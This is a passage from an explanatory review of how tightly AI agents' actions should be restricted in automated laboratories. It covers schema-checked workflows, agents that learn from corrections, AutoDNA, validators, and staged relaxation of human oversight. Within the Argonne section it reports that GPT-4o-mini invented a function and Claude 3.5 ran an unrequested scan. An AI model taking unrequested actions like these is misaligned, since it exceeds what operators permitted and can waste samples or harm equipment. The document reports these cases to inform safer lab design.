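| Device limits | Little effect | No extreme settings | Effects beyond the limits stay hidden | Usually little effect |
| Fixed script | None | None | None | Only faults that its authors covered |

Limiting a model's commands does little to stop it from understanding a goal, because it does that in text before any tool call. The other abilities need physical actions, and how much losing them matters depends on the work. QuEra's saved script can't adapt to a new goal, but that doesn't matter when the only task is to return a laser to its frequency.

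### What industrial researchers asked for

Strickland, Vijeta and colleagues (2026), in *Talk Freely, Execute Strictly*, asked 18 experts at ten industrial organisations what they wanted from conversational AI in research. The organisations worked in fields such as speciality chemicals, food and semiconductor materials. (One of the ten was an independent consultant.)

The experts wanted results that enter the scientific record to come from stable, repeatable operations, which one chemistry team contrasted with "playing with a chatbot". But the experts also wanted to try alternatives without rebuilding a workflow each time. A materials specialist estimated that about three-quarters of formulation work recombines known ingredients with small variations. A schema can allow this fairly easily, since swapping one listed ingredient for another changes only a value in a field.

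A keyword search of the transcripts sorted the experts' remarks into 17 themes. The six themes that the team linked to determinism averaged 88 mentions each (527 in total), and the four linked to flexibility averaged 75 (300 in total). But the determinism group included "system integration", with 191 mentions, and wanting to connect an agent to the company database isn't obviously the same as wanting repeatability. Without that theme, the determinism average falls to 67. The interviews are decent evidence that researchers want both determinism and flexibility, but they don't show which matters more.

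All the participants came through the customer relationships of Intellegens, a software company that eight of the ten authors are affiliated with. Strickland and colleagues acknowledge that this convenience sample may over-represent firms that already invest in machine learning.

### Twenty systems on two scales

The team then scored 20 software systems from 1 to 5 on execution determinism and on conversational flexibility. A 5 for determinism means the system runs explicit workflows that software has checked beforehand, and a 5 for flexibility means free-form language drives its actions directly, with minimal structural constraint.

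None of the 20 systems got the top score on both scales. Only two, OpenAI's tool-calling interface and Microsoft's Copilot Studio with Power Automate, scored at least 3.5 on both. In each, software checks every tool call before it runs.

Much of this trade-off follows from the definitions, because a system can hardly run only checked workflows and also let language drive its actions with almost no structure. Strickland and colleagues accept that the trade-off is partly structural. The definitions do allow a system to score 5 for determinism and 4 for flexibility, so the absence of such a system is more informative to a developer than the absence of one with the top score on both.

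Three language models, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, gave the scores, each rating every system in five fresh sessions. Their agreement was high, at 0.80 for determinism and 0.98 for flexibility, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the models had the same instructions and could look up the same public documentation, so they could all have misread them in the same way. ChatGPT, which OpenAI makes, also gave a third of the scores for OpenAI's own product. Ratings by people who had used the systems would be a better check.

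The list also consists mostly of chatbots, coding assistants and data-processing software. These can usually rerun a failed job easily, but a laboratory often can't do the same with a sample.

### Free conversation, checked workflows

Strickland and colleagues propose schema-gated orchestration, which separates conversation from execution. The model may discuss anything, suggest plans and ask questions, but nothing runs unless the complete workflow passes an automated check.

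Checking a complete workflow catches errors that checking each call separately misses. In one example, a workflow loads a dataset, trains a model to predict a property, and uses that model to design new materials. Each call can be valid even though the dataset has no column for the property. Similarly, a laboratory procedure could fill a 96-well plate and send it to a centrifuge rotor that takes only tubes. Before the first step runs, the workflow check compares each step's output with the input the next step requires.

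Suppose a user asks for a new alloy with little chromium. The model searches a registry of approved workflows, finds one for alloy design and prompts the user for the missing values. The workflow runs after the request passes the software's checks. If the user then changes one setting, the software checks the request again, and the two runs are directly comparable because nothing else has changed.

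With this design, the system can still understand new goals and handle small variations easily. It loses more of its ability to compose procedures, because the model picks workflows from the registry and doesn't build them during a session. If no workflow fits, the system must refuse or send the user to a separate process for writing one. Strickland and colleagues recognise that frontier research may lack suitable workflows where it most needs flexibility.

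The suggested measures are to adapt existing workflows as templates, let a model draft the schema for a new tool, and keep community tools in a separate tier of the registry with its own review rules. These would shorten the wait for a new workflow, but they wouldn't help much if an unstable by-product will be gone in ten minutes.

Nobody has yet measured how often users of such a system would find no suitable workflow, or how much the questions would slow them down. The team was still building a test version when it published the proposal.

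*From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, 2026) describes a less strict arrangement, in which an agent composes new laboratory protocols while software validates them and returns errors for correction. The agent produced a successful protocol on the first attempt in 97% of cases across three simulated laboratories for chemistry, biology and materials science. Simulated equipment doesn't clog or drift, so this result is stronger evidence about composing protocols than about running them.

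### A reactor with no instructions

The ability to pursue unexpected results is harder to test because the chemistry may already be in the model's training data. In *LLM Agents for Knowledge Discovery in Atomic Layer Processing*, Werbrouck, Lindsay and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by inventing the chemicals. Atomic layer processing adds or removes material in very thin layers, often with gases that react with a surface until no reactive sites remain. The agent controlled a simulated reactor and received only measurements of pressure and changes in mass. Its one task was to describe how the system behaved.

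With two fast-reacting chemicals, the agent found in all three runs that the reactions stopped by themselves, and it used them to grow a film in a controlled way. It then had time left to vary the temperature and the length of the gas pulses.

The team next made one reaction slower and its chemical less volatile. An expert would have heated that chemical from 300 to 550 kelvin and supplied it for at least 40 seconds at a time. In every run, the agent instead settled on a process with very little growth. Doubling the experimental time from 3,600 to 7,200 seconds didn't help.

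The team then gave the agent a rule of thumb for how much a single layer weighs, which let it recognise that its films were too thin. In one of three runs, the agent still got stuck. In another, it found growth caused by the chemical decomposing and mislabelled it. In the third, it discovered the slow reaction and completed it.

Limits that seem ordinary could have made that discovery impossible. If a developer had capped the chemical's temperature at 450 kelvin or each pulse at 20 seconds, the agent could not have followed the expert's route, and its report would have described a poor process with no sign that a better one existed. Just as importantly, flexibility alone was not enough. The agent already had all the freedom it needed in the earlier runs, but it lacked a fact about layer weights.

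With four chemicals, the three runs explored different parts of the system. One used a chemical as a cleaning agent without recognising that it was etching the film, while another concentrated on etching and never described growth from the main pair of chemicals. Comparing reports from several agents run separately could therefore reveal more than running one agent for longer.

The team's warm-up exercise, a guessing game, shows why rare effects need a large budget. The agent had to discover which words an imaginary market would reject. The market rejected words containing "p" or "m", which make up about 32% of common English words, so twenty random words would almost certainly include a rejection. If it had rejected only words containing "z", which make up 1.3%, the chance would have been about 23%. Most of the models stopped too early and did much better when the prompt required a set number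 of tries. But a larger budget doesn't always help, as the Toronto campaign that measured every well in sequence showed.

The study by Werbrouck and colleagues suggests that an agent can explore through a small set of typed controls, as long as the ranges are wide and nobody fixes the answer in advance. However, the study used few runs and no hardware. It also didn't compare agents under tight and loose limits, so it doesn't measure how much flexibility agents lose under tighter limits.

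### A robot that remembers corrections

An agent can also learn new procedures as people use it. Vriza, Prince and colleagues tested this at Argonne National Laboratory on an X-ray microscope and a robot arm that makes thin polymer films (*Operating advanced scientific instruments with AI agents that learn on the job*, 2025).

On the robot, the agents no longer had the ready-made routines, only low-level commands and a map of the workstation. The hardest task had 25 steps. The agents had to read a scientific paper, find the recommended coating temperature (90 °C) and speed (1 millimetre per second), and then write code to collect a glass slide or similar base, open a vial, draw up the polymer and coat the film. A person approved the code before it ran.

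All the models did much worse on the longer tasks when they worked without help. When a person corrected the agent, software stored the problem and the advice in a database and retrieved them when a similar task came up. Every model then performed better. Letting the agent compose procedures therefore meant that people had to teach it, which the removed routines would have made unnecessary for standard films.

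One microscope task was to scan a square area with a stated resolution and exposure, and the score depended on choosing the right function, motors and parameters. The supplement by Vriza and colleagues gives scores for four trials before and after teaching, which average as follows.

| Model | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 | 42% | 83% |
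| o3 | 100% | Not needed |

The trials after teaching repeated the earlier requests, one of them slightly reworded, so they mainly show that the agent could recall a correction and are weaker evidence that it could apply the lesson to a different scan. Teaching also didn't improve the models' ability to read images. The hardest task required comparing two images to find an isolated particle, and only o3 consistently located the right spot.

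Memory lets the agent gain new procedures without adding commands to its action set. The agent that reviewed the code was told in its prompt to accept only approved functions, but a validator would have been a firmer safeguard. In another task, with four trials per model, GPT-4o-mini invented a function in three trials and Claude 3.5 ran an unrequested scan in all four.

A growing memory also makes an agent harder to approve. An agent that passed its tests may behave differently after someone teaches it something new, and if the advice was wrong, the agent may keep using it. Correct advice can also become wrong later, for example if someone moves a rack. Vriza and colleagues note that drifting instruments need regular recalibration and that people must teach new procedures before the agents run them alone.

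*A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) describes ProtoPilot, an agent that learns skills while it runs but must still pass validity checks on the code it writes for devices. It can therefore add new skills without those skills determining what code is allowed.

### A laboratory built for agents

AutoDNA, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, gives its agents more freedom than most laboratories do. It makes, copies and reads DNA with more than 20 instruments. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering*, a preprint by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), explains how it works. A Russian news report, *ИИ полностью заменил биологов в лаборатории* (2026), covered AutoDNA's publication in *Nature* in November.

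One of AutoDNA's agents reads an instrument's manual and divides what the instrument can do into small operations called atomic services. A thermal cycler, which heats and cools samples, has one service for setting the temperature and one for starting. Each service has a plain-language description that other agents can use. In most systems described so far, a person decides which operations the agent gets, but in AutoDNA a model helps write the action set. A mistake in reading the manual could therefore leave out a useful operation or allow a harmful one.

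When asked to write code for a DNA test without these services, the agent produced only general instructions, such as "incubate", that no machine could run. With the services, it wrote working code. It also added an unrequested step to close the tubes during heating and identified that its first draft would have heated empty wells. Defining the operations more precisely therefore helped the agent compose a procedure, because it had specific operations to combine.

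The agents also chose what to vary when they improved a method for making DNA. They changed the washing buffer, added a detergent, and raised the concentrations of a cobalt salt, the enzyme and the DNA building blocks. The average yield per added unit rose from 93% to 98%. For a strand of eight units, that raises the share of complete strands from about 56% to 85%. The agents then tried to shorten the reaction, but stopped when the yield fell slightly. If a developer had listed only temperature and time as variables, the agents could not have made any of the changes that helped.

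AutoDNA can also recover from some conflicts. When one user's experiment needed a heater that another user's experiment was using, the system rewrote the procedure to use a free thermal cycler. This was reasonable because the procedure needed only a constant temperature. When the heating rate matters, the same substitution could change the result, so the data record should name the instrument actually used.

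In its longest demonstration, the system stored a short quotation in 78 strands of DNA and read it back. The run took 163 hours and 9,365 hardware steps, and people intervened only to refill reagents. By the bound used earlier for records with no failures, one successful run is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 95%. The run shows that the system can complete this task, but a laboratory planning to rely on the system would need many more successful runs as evidence.

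Letting the agents choose reagents and concentrations is less risky in this setting than it would be elsewhere. The volumes are tiny, the agents choose from reagents in stock, and a failed DNA strand wastes time and materials. An agent with the same freedom could do far more harm in a laboratory that makes energetic compounds by the litre.

### Does restriction block discovery?

AutoDNA's optimisation and the protein work by OpenAI and Ginkgo both support the argument that restriction blocks discovery. According to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, GPT-5 made heavy use of new reagents once the team made them available, and some that weren't on the original list ended up in the best mixtures.

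Restriction also takes up working time. Kasat complains in *Scientists Must Leverage, Not Compete with, AI Systems* that much laboratory automation relies on rigid menus that break if a protocol changes even slightly, and that weeks of reprogramming can cancel out the time saved.

The list of reagents was the limit that mattered in the Ginkgo project. GPT-5 never controlled the robots, and no evidence suggests that controlling them would have produced a better mixture. The laboratory could add reagents while keeping the machine commands fixed. In Yellowstone Public Radio's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026), Ginkgo's founders stress that people still have to provide the right questions and constraints. They sell automated laboratory work, so they have no obvious reason to understate what the system can do alone.

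Giving an agent more freedom also produces more claims to check. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* uses the A-Lab's corrected paper on new materials as its example and points out that people still have to verify and interpret what the machines produce. If an agent tests ten times as many ideas and the laboratory can confirm no more than before, most of the extra findings will remain unconfirmed.

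The objection that restriction limits flexibility is strongest for research on procedures. A chemist who wants a new way to mix or crystallise something can't find it with an agent that can only use existing methods. A laboratory could measure this loss of flexibility by giving the same agent the same budget, once with a narrow action set and once with a wide one, and having outside chemists confirm the findings. None of these studies made that comparison.

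### Will better models make it unnecessary?

Better models make some errors less often. On Argonne's scanning task, o3 was right every time without being taught, while GPT-4o-mini chose the wrong motors and parameters every time. With a better model, a check that only catches such mistakes may no longer be worth the delay.

Acharya, Al Amin and Qin (2026), in *Structure Before Intelligence*, tested the contributions of models and checks separately. They inserted faults such as outdated inputs into two computational workflows and counted the invalid results released in 60 test cases. Fixed rules without validation released 37. Validating every candidate result released none. Using an estimate of each result's risk also released none, with 31% fewer validation steps, but released somewhat fewer correct results. Adding a language model to choose repairs and review the results made no measurable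 difference.

This is good evidence that the checks stopped bad results in those workflows, but weaker evidence about future models. The investigators inserted the faults, so a better model could not have avoided them, and the model could only choose from a fixed menu in a system it couldn't override. Acharya and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept.

A more general reply is that many failures don't come from poor reasoning. In Toronto, for example, two of the 12 refusals happened because another session was using the instrument, which even a better model could not have detected unless the software reported it. People also tend to give better models longer tasks. If a model makes a tenth as many errors per step but works through ten times as many steps, its chance of finishing without an error hardly changes.

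This argument is convincing for some restrictions, especially prompts and menus that compensate for an agent's weak coding or planning. It doesn't apply to a heater's thermal cut-out, which also protects against equipment faults.

### Safe steps, bad combinations

Another criticism is that restriction gives false comfort, since permitted actions can still combine badly. Six permitted heating steps can together heat a sample for a day, and two harmless residues can react in a waste bottle. Schema-gated orchestration partly addresses this problem by checking the complete workflow, but it can check only the relationships that somebody has declared. Strickland and colleagues say that a valid workflow may still be scientifically inappropriate.

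AutoDNA merges compatible procedures so that they can share instruments, which cut one set of experiments from 1,435 minutes to 399. But procedures that pass a check separately can still fail when combined. If two procedures would each fill 60% of the same waste bottle, for example, running both would overflow it. The software therefore has to check the merged plan, and check it again if another user adds a procedure.

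Limits on totals work better here than limits on single steps. A cap on the total heat, waste or light that a sample or vessel receives applies no matter which actions contributed to that total. Such caps also reduce flexibility, because one user's experiment can use up the allowance another user needs. They also require accurate records of what each sample or vessel has already received.

The criticism is right that a list of safe actions doesn't make a laboratory safe, but the list is still useful. With fewer and smaller actions, a developer has fewer combinations to consider and is more likely to find the total that needs a limit.

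### Widening the action set by stages

Several of the organisations interviewed said researchers would check the first results by hand and relax oversight only after the system had behaved consistently. A laboratory can relax oversight in several ways, and each needs different evidence.

| What widens | Evidence to gather first | What the evidence can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A range, such as a higher maximum temperature | A hazard estimate at the new limit, then supervised runs just above the old one | Long or repeated exposure |
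| A list of reagents or methods | A review of each addition alongside everything already listed, then a small test | Hazards that need three or more substances |
| Freedom to compose procedures | Whole-procedure checks, simulation, then supervised runs of unfamiliar requests | Physical effects missing from the simulation |
| A memory of taught procedures | Tests with new wording and layouts, and a person's approval of each saved procedure | Later changes to the equipment |
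| Work without approval | Enough supervised runs in which the reviewer changed nothing | Rare failures, and errors the reviewer overlooked |
| Free code on a device | Deliberate attempts to exceed the driver's and device's limits | Another route to the device |

Even one addition to the list of allowed reagents adds many combinations to review. If an agent already has 50 reagents, one more creates 50 new pairs and 1,225 new groups of three. A laboratory could first allow the new reagent only in tiny volumes or with a few other reagents.

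Agents can test new procedures in simulation first. VERID, the simulated laboratory from *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*, lets them try many designs faster than real time. It works as an accounting engine, so it should be good at detecting when a well will run out of liquid. A successful simulated run would be poor evidence that a new reaction is cool enough for its vessel unless someone had supplied the relevant chemistry.

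Facilities might also widen agents' access by type of work. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) describes assistants that handle routine setup, calibration, monitoring and recovery from familiar failures, so that scientists can concentrate on the purpose of the experiment. Routine work is a sensible place to start because people know what a correct result looks like, but mistakes in it can still have serious consequences. A wrong calibration can spoil every measurement that follows, so calibration may deserve more checking than a single unusual measurement.

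The number of supervised runs an agent should complete before working without approval depends on how harmful a failure would be. By the bound used earlier, 300 independent runs without a failure support a failure rate below 1%, and at ten minutes each they take 50 hours. That might justify letting an agent repeat an inexpensive measurement alone. If a failure could injure someone and the laboratory would accept no more than one failure in 10,000 runs, it would need 30,000 runs without a failure, or about seven months of continuous operation. For such actions, it is more practical to make a failure less harmful, by using smaller amounts or an independent interlock, than to complete that many runs.

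The evidence also goes out of date, because a new model, a new memory or a replaced instrument can change the failure rate. The laboratory should repeat at least some tests after each change and be ready to restore an old limit. Even when widening the limits succeeds, it doesn't have to be permanent. Once AutoDNA's agents had found a good way to make DNA, the team saved the procedure, and the agents retrieved it for the storage demonstration instead of searching again.
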